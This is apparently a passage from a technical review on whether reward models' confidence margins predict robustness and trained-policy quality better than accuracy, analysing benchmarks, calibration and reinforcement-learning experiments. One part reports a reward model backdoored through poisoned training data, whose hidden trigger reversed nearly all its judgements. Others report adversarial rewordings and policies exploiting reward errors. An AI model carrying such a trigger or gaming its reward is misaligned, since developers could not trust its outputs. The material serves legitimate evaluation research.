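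Peng and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to WildReward's scores on half of RM-Bench's normal pairs and tested it on the other half. Expected calibration error was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM. They probably fitted ArmoRM's scores too. If its raw margins on these pairs are also tiny, its probabilities without fitting would all be near 0.5, and with an accuracy of about 71% its error would be above 20%. If they did fit its scores, scale can't explain the remaining 8.81%, and ArmoRM's margins follow its accuracy less closely than WildReward's do.

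### Whether a fitted scale carries over

Both halves of that test came from the same benchmark. A temperature that fits one set of pairs may not fit another, or parts of the same set. Suppose a model has a margin of 2 on every pair and is right on 90% of maths pairs and 60% of chat pairs. On an equal mixture of the two, the best temperature turns every margin into a probability of 0.75. Calibration error on the mixture is zero, but the probability is 15 points too low for maths and 15 points too high for chat.

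No single temperature could calibrate Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 at every difficulty level of RM-Bench. Peng and colleagues report that the model is right on 88.9% of the easy pairs, 71.9% of the normal ones and 42.1% of the hard ones. Temperature scaling never gives a model's pick a probability below 0.5, so on the hard pairs the model would be overconfident by at least 7.9 points on average.

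This is a problem when measuring the effect of perturbations, which deliberately move the text away from the data used for the fit. It is better to keep the original temperature and report accuracy and calibration error on the perturbed pairs as well, since fitting a new temperature to those pairs might hide the loss of confidence that the test is meant to find. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) uses both measures to study reward models when the language of the prompts or responses changes.

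### Using the other responses to a prompt

Evaluators can also set the scale without labels, by comparing a margin with the spread of scores for the same prompt. *DARC* (2026), which combines scores from several reward models, subtracts each model's mean score for the prompt and divides by the standard deviation. The mean cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's, so the normalised margin is

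$$\tilde m = \frac{m}{s(x)}$$

where $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of the scores for prompt $x$. Razin and colleagues normalise rewards in their experiments for a similar reason, since multiplying scores by $c$ multiplies their variance by $c^2$.

This method needs more than the two responses in a preference pair. With only two scores, the sample standard deviation is $|m|/\sqrt{2}$, so every normalised margin is 1.41 or −1.41. Every correct judgement then has a preference confidence of 0.80 and every wrong one 0.20, so preference confidence adds no information beyond accuracy.

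With more responses, the result depends on which ones the evaluator includes. If four responses score 2.0, 1.2, 0.3 and −1.0, the normalised margin between the top two is 0.62. If the worst response scores −10 instead, the margin falls to 0.14, although the top two scores are the same. The method also assumes that responses to every prompt vary about equally in quality. When the responses to a prompt are all equally good, the method divides by a small spread and turns trivial differences into large margins.

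The Ties test in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 uses a better unit, the spread of a model's scores among answers known to be equally correct. That spread shows how much the scores vary without good reason, which is close to what an evaluator needs to know about perturbations. However, few prompts come with a list of equally correct answers.

Converting scores to ranks removes even more of the scale. An evaluator can sample many responses from a policy and replace each score with the share of samples that score lower. Every increasing transformation, including cubing, leaves these shares unchanged. *InfAlign* (2024) compared scores with ranks for 100 responses to each of ten prompts, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The relation between the two varied from prompt to prompt, so the same score margin can separate responses that are close in rank on one prompt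 and far apart on another, and a single temperature can't correct for this.

But converting scores to ranks removes the score differences that confidence is supposed to measure. If a policy gives nearly the same answer 100 times, the highest- and lowest-scoring versions will be at opposite ends of the ranking even if their scores differ by 0.01. Ranks also depend on the policy, so a reward model's confidence in the same pair would change as training changed the responses the pair is ranked against.

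## Whether low-confidence judgements are the ones that fail

A single reward model's margins are all on the same scale, so an evaluator can at least compare the small ones with the large ones. Judgements with small margins might be wrong more often, and the correct ones among them might reverse more easily when the text changes. These are separate claims, because error rates are measured across different pairs, while reversal rates are measured by perturbing the same pair. The case for measuring confidence depends on the claim about reversals, since the judgements that worry Zang and colleagues are already correct, but most of the evidence is about errors.

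### How often small margins are wrong

Zhu and colleagues gave preference pairs to Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, and had it answer A or B without writing out its reasoning. They grouped the answers by decisiveness. Accuracy rose with decisiveness on three training sets (one mixed, one of code and one of maths). The same was true of six other language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on those three sets and on RewardBench and RM-Bench.

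They also trained Qwen3-14B as a judge and split its immediate verdicts at a decisiveness of 5. The table includes results on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs whose labels reflect objective correctness. The last column combines the two error rates.

| | Share of verdicts at 5 or above | Errors at 5 or above | Errors below 5 | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67.3% | 3.0% | 19.0% | 8.2% |
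| RM-Bench | 58.7% | 12.5% | 37.3% | 22.7% |
| JudgeBench | 33.9% | 22.9% | 42.9% | 36.1% |

Weak verdicts were wrong about six times as often as firm ones on RewardBench, three times as often on RM-Bench and twice as often on JudgeBench. Disputes about taste can't explain all of this, because the gap also appears on JudgeBench. One weak verdict, with a decisiveness of 1.62, concerned F-centres, defects that give crystals their colour. The judge chose a polished answer that put the trapped electrons in the wrong kind of gap in the crystal. In another, with a decisiveness of 0.13, it preferred a refusal to a harmless answer about making a weapon in the game Minecraft.

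Still, most of the weak verdicts were right, including four out of five on RewardBench.

A given level of decisiveness also doesn't correspond to a fixed error rate. The judge's firm verdicts on JudgeBench were wrong more often than its weak verdicts on RewardBench. If its probabilities were calibrated, verdicts with a decisiveness of 5 or more would be wrong at most 0.7% of the time, but the actual rates were 4 to 34 times as high. So decisiveness can be used to identify the less reliable verdicts within a benchmark, but not to estimate their error rate.

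A model can also be less decisive without being worse. Zhu and colleagues found that training made their judge less decisive overall, but its immediate verdicts were more accurate than the original Qwen3-14B's on all three benchmarks. On RM-Bench, for example, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 74.8%.

The results for WildReward are similar. On RM-Bench's normal pairs, the more decisive half of its judgements was 87% accurate. Accuracy over all the normal pairs was 78.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 77.0% for the 4-billion-parameter one. Peng and colleagues don't specify which version the 87% refers to, but the other half must have been about 70% accurate if it was the larger version, or 67% if it was the smaller one. Either way, judgements with smaller margins were more than twice as likely to be wrong.

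### Whether correct judgements with small margins reverse more easily

An evaluator could test the claim about reversals directly by grouping a model's correct judgements by margin, applying the same perturbation to every pair and counting the reversals in each group. Studies of reward models don't seem to report reversals by margin, whether for paraphrase, reformatting or swapped order. Zang and colleagues could run this test with the scores from their audit of 26 models.

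*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design to study how a language model's answer changes when the prompt suggests a different one. For each model, it ranks questions by how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one, then divides them into fifths. An answer flips only if the suggestion shifts the model's preference by at least as much as this lead, so a model that flips less often may have started with larger leads without being any more resistant to suggestion. The study therefore compares suggestions among questions with similar leads.

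The same arithmetic applies to reward models. If perturbations changed every margin by a similar amount, small margins would reverse more often, but how much a perturbation changes the margin can depend on the pair.

Suppose two responses differ by a single word and the margin between their scores is 0.1. A random username in the prompt may change both scores by nearly the same amount, which leaves the margin almost unchanged. If the changes in the margin average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.02, the judgement will almost never reverse. Now suppose a long, heavily formatted response beats a short plain one by 3, and reformatting causes changes in the margin that also average zero but have a standard deviation of 4. That judgement will reverse about 23% of the time, although its margin is 30 times as large.

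The first pair resembles the two nearly identical explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A small margin there shows that the model barely distinguishes a true statement from a false one, but not how easily their ranking would reverse under changes that affect both explanations equally.

Reversal rates also need a baseline when a model's output varies between runs. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested three frontier language models on clinical decisions, rewording the cases to five different degrees. After rewording, fewer than 9% of decisions on average differed from the model's usual choice. When the researchers repeated the original wording, 3% differed, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two rates. The study did not test reward judgements, but its results suggest that ordinary rewording may have little effect on a capable model's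 choices.

### Judges that change their answer with the order

Swapping the order of two responses is a useful perturbation because it can't change which response is better. It doesn't affect a reward model that scores each response separately, but it can affect a generative judge that reads both together.

Averaging accuracy over the two orders hides this instability. If a judge picks whichever response comes first, it will be right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on that pair is exactly 50%. Over a whole test set,

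$$\text{average accuracy} = R + \frac{I}{2}$$

where $R$ is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders and $I$ is the share on which its answer changes.

*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for language models that compare edited images. Qwen3-VL-8B had an average accuracy of 62.0%, but its choice changed with the order on 44.1% of pairs. By the formula, it was right in both orders on 40% of pairs and wrong in both on 16%. Qwen3.5-9B had an average accuracy of 51.4% and changed its choice on 54.7% of pairs, so it was right in both orders on 24%. A judge with Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy whose choices never changed with the order would be right in both orders on 62% of pairs.

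Bai and colleagues don't break the changes down by decisiveness, and a judge can be decisive in one order but still change its verdict in the other. Suppose a judge favours the correct response by 0.5 on the log-probability scale and favours whichever response comes first by 3. If the correct response comes first, its margin is 3.5 and its preference confidence is 0.97. If it comes second, its margin is −2.5 and its preference confidence is 0.08. The judge appears decisive both times, and an evaluator can see the contradiction only by comparing the two orders. The average preference confidence is 0.52, which correctly reflects how weak the judge's preference is.

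### How often correct rankings can be reversed

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) measures how often small changes to the text can reverse a reward model's correct judgements. It covers four models and two sets of pairs, one about harmlessness and one about truthfulness. Depending on the model and the data, 28% to 64% of the correct judgements flipped after rewording meant to preserve the meaning. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest open reward models, the figures were 41% on harmlessness and 63% on truthfulness.

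These rates are closer to the worst case than to what ordinary users would cause, because the researchers searched for rewordings that would reverse each judgement. They also relied on a language model to preserve the meaning, so in some reversals the rewording may have changed which response is better.

The results aren't broken down by initial margin, so they don't show whether the judgements that reversed were weak ones. Some indirect evidence suggests they were. In the published figures, rewording reversed a larger share of correct judgements where initial accuracy was lower (a correlation of −0.90 across the eight combinations of model and dataset). If a model is little better than guessing, many of its correct judgements may be lucky guesses with small margins. But eight data points from four models can't establish this, and the two datasets also differ in length and subject.

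One result shows, even without the breakdown, that judgements with large margins can reverse too. The study includes a reward model in which other researchers had planted a hidden trigger by corrupting 10% of its training data. Adding the trigger to the prompt reversed 96.9% of the model's correct judgements on the truthfulness pairs. Even if the remaining 3.1% were all among the fifth of judgements with the largest margins, at least 84% of that fifth must have reversed, so high confidence on the original text offered hardly any protection.

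A hidden trigger is an extreme case, because somebody designed it to reverse the model's preferences. But superficial phrases added to the responses had a similar effect on Beaver-7B, a safety-trained reward model with no planted trigger. They reversed 99.4% of its correct judgements about truthfulness, so they must have reversed at least 97% of the fifth of those judgements with the largest margins. Without the phrases, Beaver-7B ranked only 14.4% of the truthfulness pairs correctly, so even its largest correct margins may have been small in absolute terms.

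### Large margins with a superficial cause

A large margin protects a judgement only if the features that produced the margin remain after the perturbation. If a reward model scores a response much higher because of its layout, changing the layout can remove the whole margin.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five superficial features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write two versions of an answer, one with the feature exaggerated. Three people judged each pair. The researchers compared the majority view with the choices of three language models used as judges and four reward models trained on the same preference dataset.

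The models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. They also chose formatted responses 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked those too, so disagreement was only about 15%. A strong preference for a feature is therefore not a fault in itself. (Bharadwaj and colleagues call the disagreement "miscalibration", but it compares choices and doesn't involve probabilities.)

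Some of these preferences may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response was formatted, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, a small imbalance that a model could still learn to rely on. On the test pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

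These results use only the sign of the score difference, so they don't show whether the models were confident. But formatting can have a large effect on confidence, as it did for ArmoRM in the 26-model audit. Zhu and colleagues also describe confident mistakes with a recognisable cause. In one example, a user asks how best to destroy an old building on their own property. Their judge preferred a refusal to a safety-conscious guide to demolition, with a decisiveness of 5.62. It seems to have reacted to the word "destroy", and it defended the refusal when the researchers made it reconsider.

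Large margins can also come from the way a model is trained. Bai and colleagues found that a Bradley-Terry-style objective kept raising their model's scores for preferred images and lowering its scores for the others, even after the model had ranked the pair correctly. They replaced it with an objective that stops rewarding a wider gap between scores once the gap reaches a set size. Under the original objective, a large margin could partly reflect how long training had continued.

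Reward models were making confident judgements for the wrong reasons before the current benchmarks existed. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on comparisons of simulated robot behaviour. Some reached 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons and still rewarded the wrong thing. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The reward model ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but it had learned to reward speed because fast movement was slightly more common in the better training examples.

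An arm trained on this reward spun rapidly and reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. The reward model gave the spinning arm an average score of 45.0 and the successful arm 3.4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that margin implies a near-certain preference for spinning. Measuring accuracy and confidence on ordinary pairs would not have revealed the mistake, because the training examples contained nothing like the spinning arm.

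### What a small margin is evidence of

A small margin is a good reason to check a judgement. On RewardBench, a third of the verdicts from Zhu and colleagues' judge were weak, and these contained three quarters of its errors. But checking only the weak verdicts would miss the confident errors, and having the same model reconsider may not fix them. When forced to reflect on its confident errors, the judge corrected 10 of 61 on RewardBench, 8 of 48 on JudgeBench and 385 of 877 on RM-Bench.

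A small margin on a correct judgement means that the model only slightly prefers the better response. Whether the margin is small or large, an evaluator has to change the text and score the pair again to find out if a typo or a translation would reverse the preference.

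## Whether confidence says more than accuracy about the trained model

Developers care about a reward model's weak or reversed judgements mainly because they affect the policy trained on it. An evaluator could train one policy on each of many reward models and check whether confidence or accuracy better predicts which policies turn out well. This takes a lot of compute because every reward model needs its own training run, and each experiment so far has covered about ten reward models or fewer.

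### The test of Reward Auditor

Zang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on ten of the reward models they had audited, five with low suitability risk and five with high. Suitability risk here is the standardised fall in confidence when RM-Bench's chat pairs are perturbed. They used each reward model to train two policies from the same fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One policy trained on clean prompts. The other trained on prompts with typos, usernames and similar noise, and was given extra instructions to write responses with features such as Markdown or another language.

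GPT-4o then compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts. It was instructed to judge logic, accuracy and depth and to ignore style, format and language. The outcome for each reward model is the win rate of the policy from the perturbed setting against the policy from the clean setting.

Suitability risk had a rank correlation of −0.881 with this win rate, so reward models that lost more confidence tended to produce policies with lower win rates. The change in accuracy had a correlation of only −0.261 with the win rate (p = 0.467).

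The second minus sign is odd. Zang and colleagues define the change as accuracy on the perturbed pairs relative to the original ones, and call it "accuracy improvement". Reward models that keep their accuracy ought to produce policies with higher win rates, so a useful measure would correlate positively. Taken at face value, −0.261 means that policies did slightly worse when accuracy held up better. If the calculation in fact used the drop in accuracy, the sign is the expected one. Ten models can't settle this, because the 95% interval around −0.261 runs from about −0.77 to 0.44. The interval around −0.881 runs from about −0.97 to −0.56, so the relation with risk is unlikely to be pure chance. (Ten models without ties can't produce exactly −0.881, since the nearest possible values are −0.879 and −0.891. Either some models tied or the calculation left some out.)

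The choice of models also favours the risk measure, because the researchers chose two groups of five that were far apart on risk. If every low-risk model produced a policy with a higher win rate than every high-risk model, but the order within each group was random, the rank correlation would still average −0.76. Most of the −0.881 could therefore reflect the difference between the two groups. The accuracy measure had no such advantage, because the researchers did not choose the models to differ in how well their accuracy held up. If the ten models were the extremes of the 26 audited, a correlation of roughly −0.88 among them would correspond to about −0.78 across all 26, which would still be strong.

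Accuracy was also at a disadvantage because there were only 129 chat pairs. Even translation usually changed accuracy by three pairs or fewer, and differences that small between models are largely noise. With a few thousand pairs, the change in accuracy might have predicted the win rates much better, so the result doesn't show that confidence contains information that a larger accuracy test would miss.

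The win rate is also limited because it compares two policies from the same reward model, so it doesn't show which reward model produces the best policy. A reward model that gives every response the same score, which Reward Auditor would pass, would do well on this measure. Both of its policies would stay about as good as the starting model, so its win rate would be near 50%. Both predictors are changes under perturbation, and Zang and colleagues don't report how well accuracy or mean confidence on clean pairs would have predicted the win rate.

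The experiment is fair evidence that a fall in a reward model's confidence under certain perturbations predicts harm when a policy trains under the same perturbations. It is much less useful for choosing between reward models for ordinary training.

### When the policy sees only the order

An earlier experiment seems to favour accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that scores reward models on 12 measures and checks those measures against human votes on trained policies. In the experiment, described in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each picked chosen and rejected responses from them. The researchers then trained one policy per reward model with DPO and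 entered the nine policies in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, collecting 12,190 votes.

On the human preference data, accuracy predicted the policies' scores best. LMArena reports that "confidence agreement" and "separability" had some predictive power, but less. From the published scores on hard prompts, the correlation with the policy's final score across the nine reward models works out at 0.71 for accuracy, 0.40 for separability and 0.12 for confidence agreement.

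Despite its name, confidence agreement seems to measure how well a reward model ranks whole chatbots, not how firmly it prefers one response to another. PPE's human data covers 20 chatbots, which form 190 pairs, and the published separability scores are all multiples of 1/190. Separability therefore seems to be the share of chatbot pairs that a reward model can tell apart, which doesn't measure firmness of preference either. Confidence agreement appears to be a similar comparison of whole chatbots.

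A more basic reason this experiment can't count against confidence is that DPO learns from which response is chosen and which is rejected, and doesn't use the reward model's scores once the pairs exist. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would produce exactly the same training data and, apart from random variation, the same policy. As with best-of-N, only the order of the scores affects the policy, so a measure of order should predict the result better than a measure of size.

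When LMArena scored reward models by their weaker categories instead of their average, the correlation between accuracy and the policies' scores rose, peaking at 0.80. LMArena's explanation is that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. This does fit Zang and colleagues' general outlook, since it supports looking for specific weaknesses, as Reward Auditor does, but here accuracy was enough to find them.

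### How well accuracy predicts the result of reinforcement learning

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested accuracy with PPO, where the size of the scores can affect training, as well as with best-of-N. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model then took a turn as the true reward while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes, which makes 90 combinations. For each one they calculated

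$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is a policy's average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised on the substitute and $\pi^*$ is the one optimised on the true reward. If optimising on the true reward raises the average from 1 to 3 and optimising on the substitute raises it to 2.2, the policy has achieved 60% of the possible gain.

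Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.753 with this share for best-of-N and 0.610 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relation weak, although 0.753 is not a weak correlation. But they also found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Their reward models differed mainly in how many flipped labels they had seen, which is the kind of difference that accuracy detects. Public reward models also differ in data, size and training objective, so accuracy may predict less well among them.

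The researchers also compared other measures, this time with five responses per prompt:

| Measure | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one pair per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy over all pairs from five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Rank correlation with the true reward | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Ordinary correlation with the true reward | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

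The third and fourth rows are a small test of whether the size of the scores matters. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, while ordinary correlation also depends on the relative size of the gaps between them. The two correlations predict the results almost equally well, even for PPO, so in this setting the gaps added very little predictive value.

Calibration error barely predicted anything, which is unsurprising because uninformative models can also have zero calibration error. The comparison did not include preference confidence, so we can infer little about it from this result.

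Wen and colleagues also worked out when accuracy ought to be enough. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus random noise, both are normally distributed, and the noise is independent of the true reward. Then accuracy fixes how much of any improvement in the reward model's score is real. Wen and colleagues solved the relation numerically, but it has a simple form. If $a$ is the accuracy on randomly chosen pairs, the real share is

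$$\cos^2\big(\pi(1-a)\big)$$

with $\pi$ here the number 3.14. At 90% accuracy about 90% of the improvement is real, and at 75% only half of it is.

Their best-of-N results didn't always follow this curve. With some choices of true reward, the true score kept rising or levelled off as selection became stricter. With others, it fell for nearly all the substitute reward models. Real errors are evidently not all independent noise. If a reward model systematically overrates some kind of bad response, optimisation will favour that kind, so errors concentrated there have a very different effect from errors scattered at random. The same number of errors gives the same accuracy in either case. Mean confidence on the test pairs wouldn't locate the errors either, unless the test included those responses.

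### Reward variance

An accurate reward model can also train a policy badly because it barely separates the responses that the policy actually writes. Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

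Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses that the policy generates independently, so it is closely related to decisiveness. Measuring it requires no labels, and a reward model can have high variance while preferring the wrong responses.

Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, adjust the probability of each response according to how far its reward lies above or below the average. If all the likely responses have almost the same reward, these differences are close to zero and the policy hardly moves. Researchers already knew that low variance makes the gradient small at the start. Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient can't grow quickly afterwards either, because the higher derivatives are small too. The time $T$ that a policy needs to raise its expected reward by a given amount satisfies

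$$T \ge C \cdot V^{-1/3}$$

where $V$ is the average reward variance over the training prompts under the starting policy. The constant $C$ depends on the size of the improvement, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the maximum response length and the structure of the policy. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of ten. The bound holds for any reward, including the true one. It works in one direction only, since low variance guarantees slow training but high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

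Some of this effect depends only on the scale of the scores. Dividing them all by ten raises the minimum time 4.6-fold, but a developer can undo this by multiplying them by ten. The proof therefore assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1. A reward model fails in a more interesting way when it uses up its range on responses the policy never writes.

In an invented example, a policy gives a good answer about half the time, a mediocre one the other half, and almost nothing else. A reward model scores the good answer 0.51, the mediocre one 0.50 and terrible answers −1, so it ranks every pair correctly. On a benchmark that pairs good answers with terrible ones, its margins are about 1.5 and its preference confidence is 0.82. But its reward variance for this policy is only 0.000025, so the policy would learn to prefer the good answer very slowly. High confidence on the benchmark doesn't prevent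 this, because the policy rarely produces terrible answers. A reward model that scored the mediocre answer 0.9 and the good one 0.1 would have a variance of 0.16, and the policy would quickly learn to prefer the mediocre answer.

A further theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward rises arbitrarily slowly, and another with very low accuracy under which it rises fast. The second model's accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses, so at most 0.2% if there are 1,000. It works because it scores one good response far above all the others, even though it ranks nearly all the remaining pairs wrongly. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response. A more general version covers almost any two levels of accuracy. These proofs show that such reward models exist, but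 they don't show how common they are.

The same reward model can also work for one policy and fail for another, because the variance of its rewards depends on which responses the policy tends to generate. A single leaderboard that ranks reward models on a fixed set of pairs can't capture this, whether it uses accuracy or confidence.

### Six reward models and one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on response pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many prompts had responses from the starting policy and how many had responses from an existing dataset. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. After normalising the scores to a common scale, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with each of the six reward models.

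| Share of prompts with the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses | Place by true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3rd |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2nd |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1st |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4th |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6th |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5th |

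The last column gives the order after one pass through the training prompts. The published table doesn't include this order, but it is the only one that fits the published rank correlations. The perfectly accurate reward model came fifth of six, behind four models that ranked about a third of the policy's own responses wrongly.

Reward variance had a correlation of 0.834 with the increase in true reward. The correlation was −0.283 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and 0.940 for a simple average of variance and accuracy (measured on both kinds of response). These figures rest on only six reward models, and the contrast between 0.834 and −0.283 comes entirely from one that the researchers built to make the point. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses have a correlation of 0.999 with each other, so they predict the gains equally well, each with a rank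 correlation of 0.6.

A real training run with that model shows that perfect accuracy isn't enough. It can't show that variance is a better predictor than accuracy among the reward models developers normally choose from, where the two may rise and fall together, as they did here.

Measuring results after one pass also favours reward models that change the policy quickly. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, as the policy began to exploit the reward model's errors. Variance affects how fast the policy changes, while accuracy matters more for whether later changes still improve it.

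A second experiment, with four public reward models, shows the limits of variance more clearly. RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate by RewardBench score (65.4) but had the highest reward variance for every starting policy. Policies trained on it had the largest increases in its own scores, but not the largest increases in the true reward. The most accurate reward model wasn't always the best one to train on either.

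Razin and colleagues' results support the view that the size of score differences matters for reinforcement learning, but they don't validate preference confidence as the way to measure it. To use the results, an evaluator would sample responses from the policy to be trained, because a benchmark of fixed pairs can't replace those samples.

### Training that rescales the rewards

Some algorithms remove the scale of the scores before using them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt and converts each reward $r_i$ to an advantage

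$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, show that if the rewards are a linear function of the true quality of the responses, the advantages are exactly those that the true quality would give. The scale cancels, but the relative gaps still count. Here are the advantages for the four responses used earlier, which scored 2.0, 1.2, 0.3 and −1.0:

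| | Original scores | Divided by 100 | Cubed | Number of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.66 | 1.34 |
| Response 2 | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.13 | 0.45 |
| Response 3 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.62 | −0.45 |
| Response 4 | −1.46 | −1.46 | −0.91 | −1.34 |

Dividing the scores by 100 doesn't change which responses are encouraged, but cubing them moves the second-best response from encouraged to discouraged, because the best response's score now raises the average above the second-best score. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, because both changes preserve the ranking. Mean preference confidence isn't a reliable sign of it either, because dividing the scores by 100 also changes the confidence.

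Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the slow start that Razin and colleagues describe, at least when the variance is low because the rewards are on a small scale. But like normalising margins, it turns trivial differences into large ones. Four equally good responses that score 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 get advantages from −1.34 to 1.34, the same as four responses that score 0, 1, 2 and 3.

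The last column of the table uses the idea behind RRC (ranking-based reward construction). Researchers usually have a generative judge compare each response with a single reference response, and use the probability of a favourable verdict as the reward. Wang and colleagues object that this probability partly reflects noise and tends to collapse towards 0 or 1 when the judge reasons before answering, so they use only the verdicts. One version of their method rewards a response for every other response in the group that it beats, and the other rewards it for every win against a fixed set of eight "anchor" responses from a reference policy.

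They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval2, a chat benchmark that reports how often a model beats a reference model's answers. With 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it responds, the win rates were:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary score from a reward model | 33.2% |
| Judge's probability against one reference | 35.8% |
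| Wins within the group | 38.7% |
| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4% |
| Wins against eight anchors, with eight votes per comparison | 41.3% |

Wang and colleagues argue that counting wins preserves the gaps between responses, because a much better response beats more competitors, but this is doubtful for wins within the group. If the judge ranks eight responses consistently, the counts run from 7 down to 0 whether the best response is far better than the next or only slightly better. Unless the judge is inconsistent, the counts record only the order. So a reward based almost entirely on order trained a better policy than one based on the judge's confidence, in a setting where the size of the rewards is supposed to matter.

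This is some of the best evidence for the accuracy side, but the winning methods compare each response with seven or eight opponents while the probability method uses only one, so part of the improvement may come from asking the judge more questions. The main results don't include the obvious control, which would average the judge's probabilities over the same eight anchors. Wang and colleagues consider the probabilities badly calibrated, so the result leaves open whether well-calibrated ones would do better than a ranking.

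### A better-calibrated reward

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) compares two judges that read a solution to a maths problem and return the probability that the final answer is correct. The first is a 26-billion-parameter judge built by FuturixAI, where Agnihotri and Kapoor work. The second uses the same underlying model and prompt, but takes its probability from the model's next-word prediction, as is usual. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted both judges' probabilities to the same 1,024 labelled answers and kept that fit fixed during training.

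The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps with a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the probabilities kept their scale. The table gives each judge's quality on the 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training, and the policy's accuracy afterwards on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. AUROC measures how well the judge separates correct answers from wrong ones.

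| Reward | Calibration error | AUROC | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 72.2% |
| Random | | | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 0.141 | 0.943 | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 0.074 | 0.956 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | | | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge had about half the calibration error of the ordinary judge, but the policy it trained was only 1.3 points better. With one training run per judge, the 95% interval for the difference is −0.5 to 3.1 points (p = 0.16), and Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge trains a better policy. Even the answer key produced a policy only 1.4 points better than the ordinary judge's, so there was little room for a difference.

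Their explanation for the small effect is that in 57% of the groups, the policy's eight answers were either all right or all wrong, so the policy could learn little from either judge. Better judgement could help only in the remaining 43%.

Even if training on the calibrated judge had clearly worked better, calibration might not have been the reason, because that judge was also better at ranking, as its higher AUROC shows. When only one of the eight answers was correct, it put that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary judge. A defender of accuracy could attribute the whole improvement to better ranking. To separate the effects of ranking and calibration, Agnihotri and Kapoor would need to train on the same judge twice, once with its probabilities distorted in a way that keeps their order.

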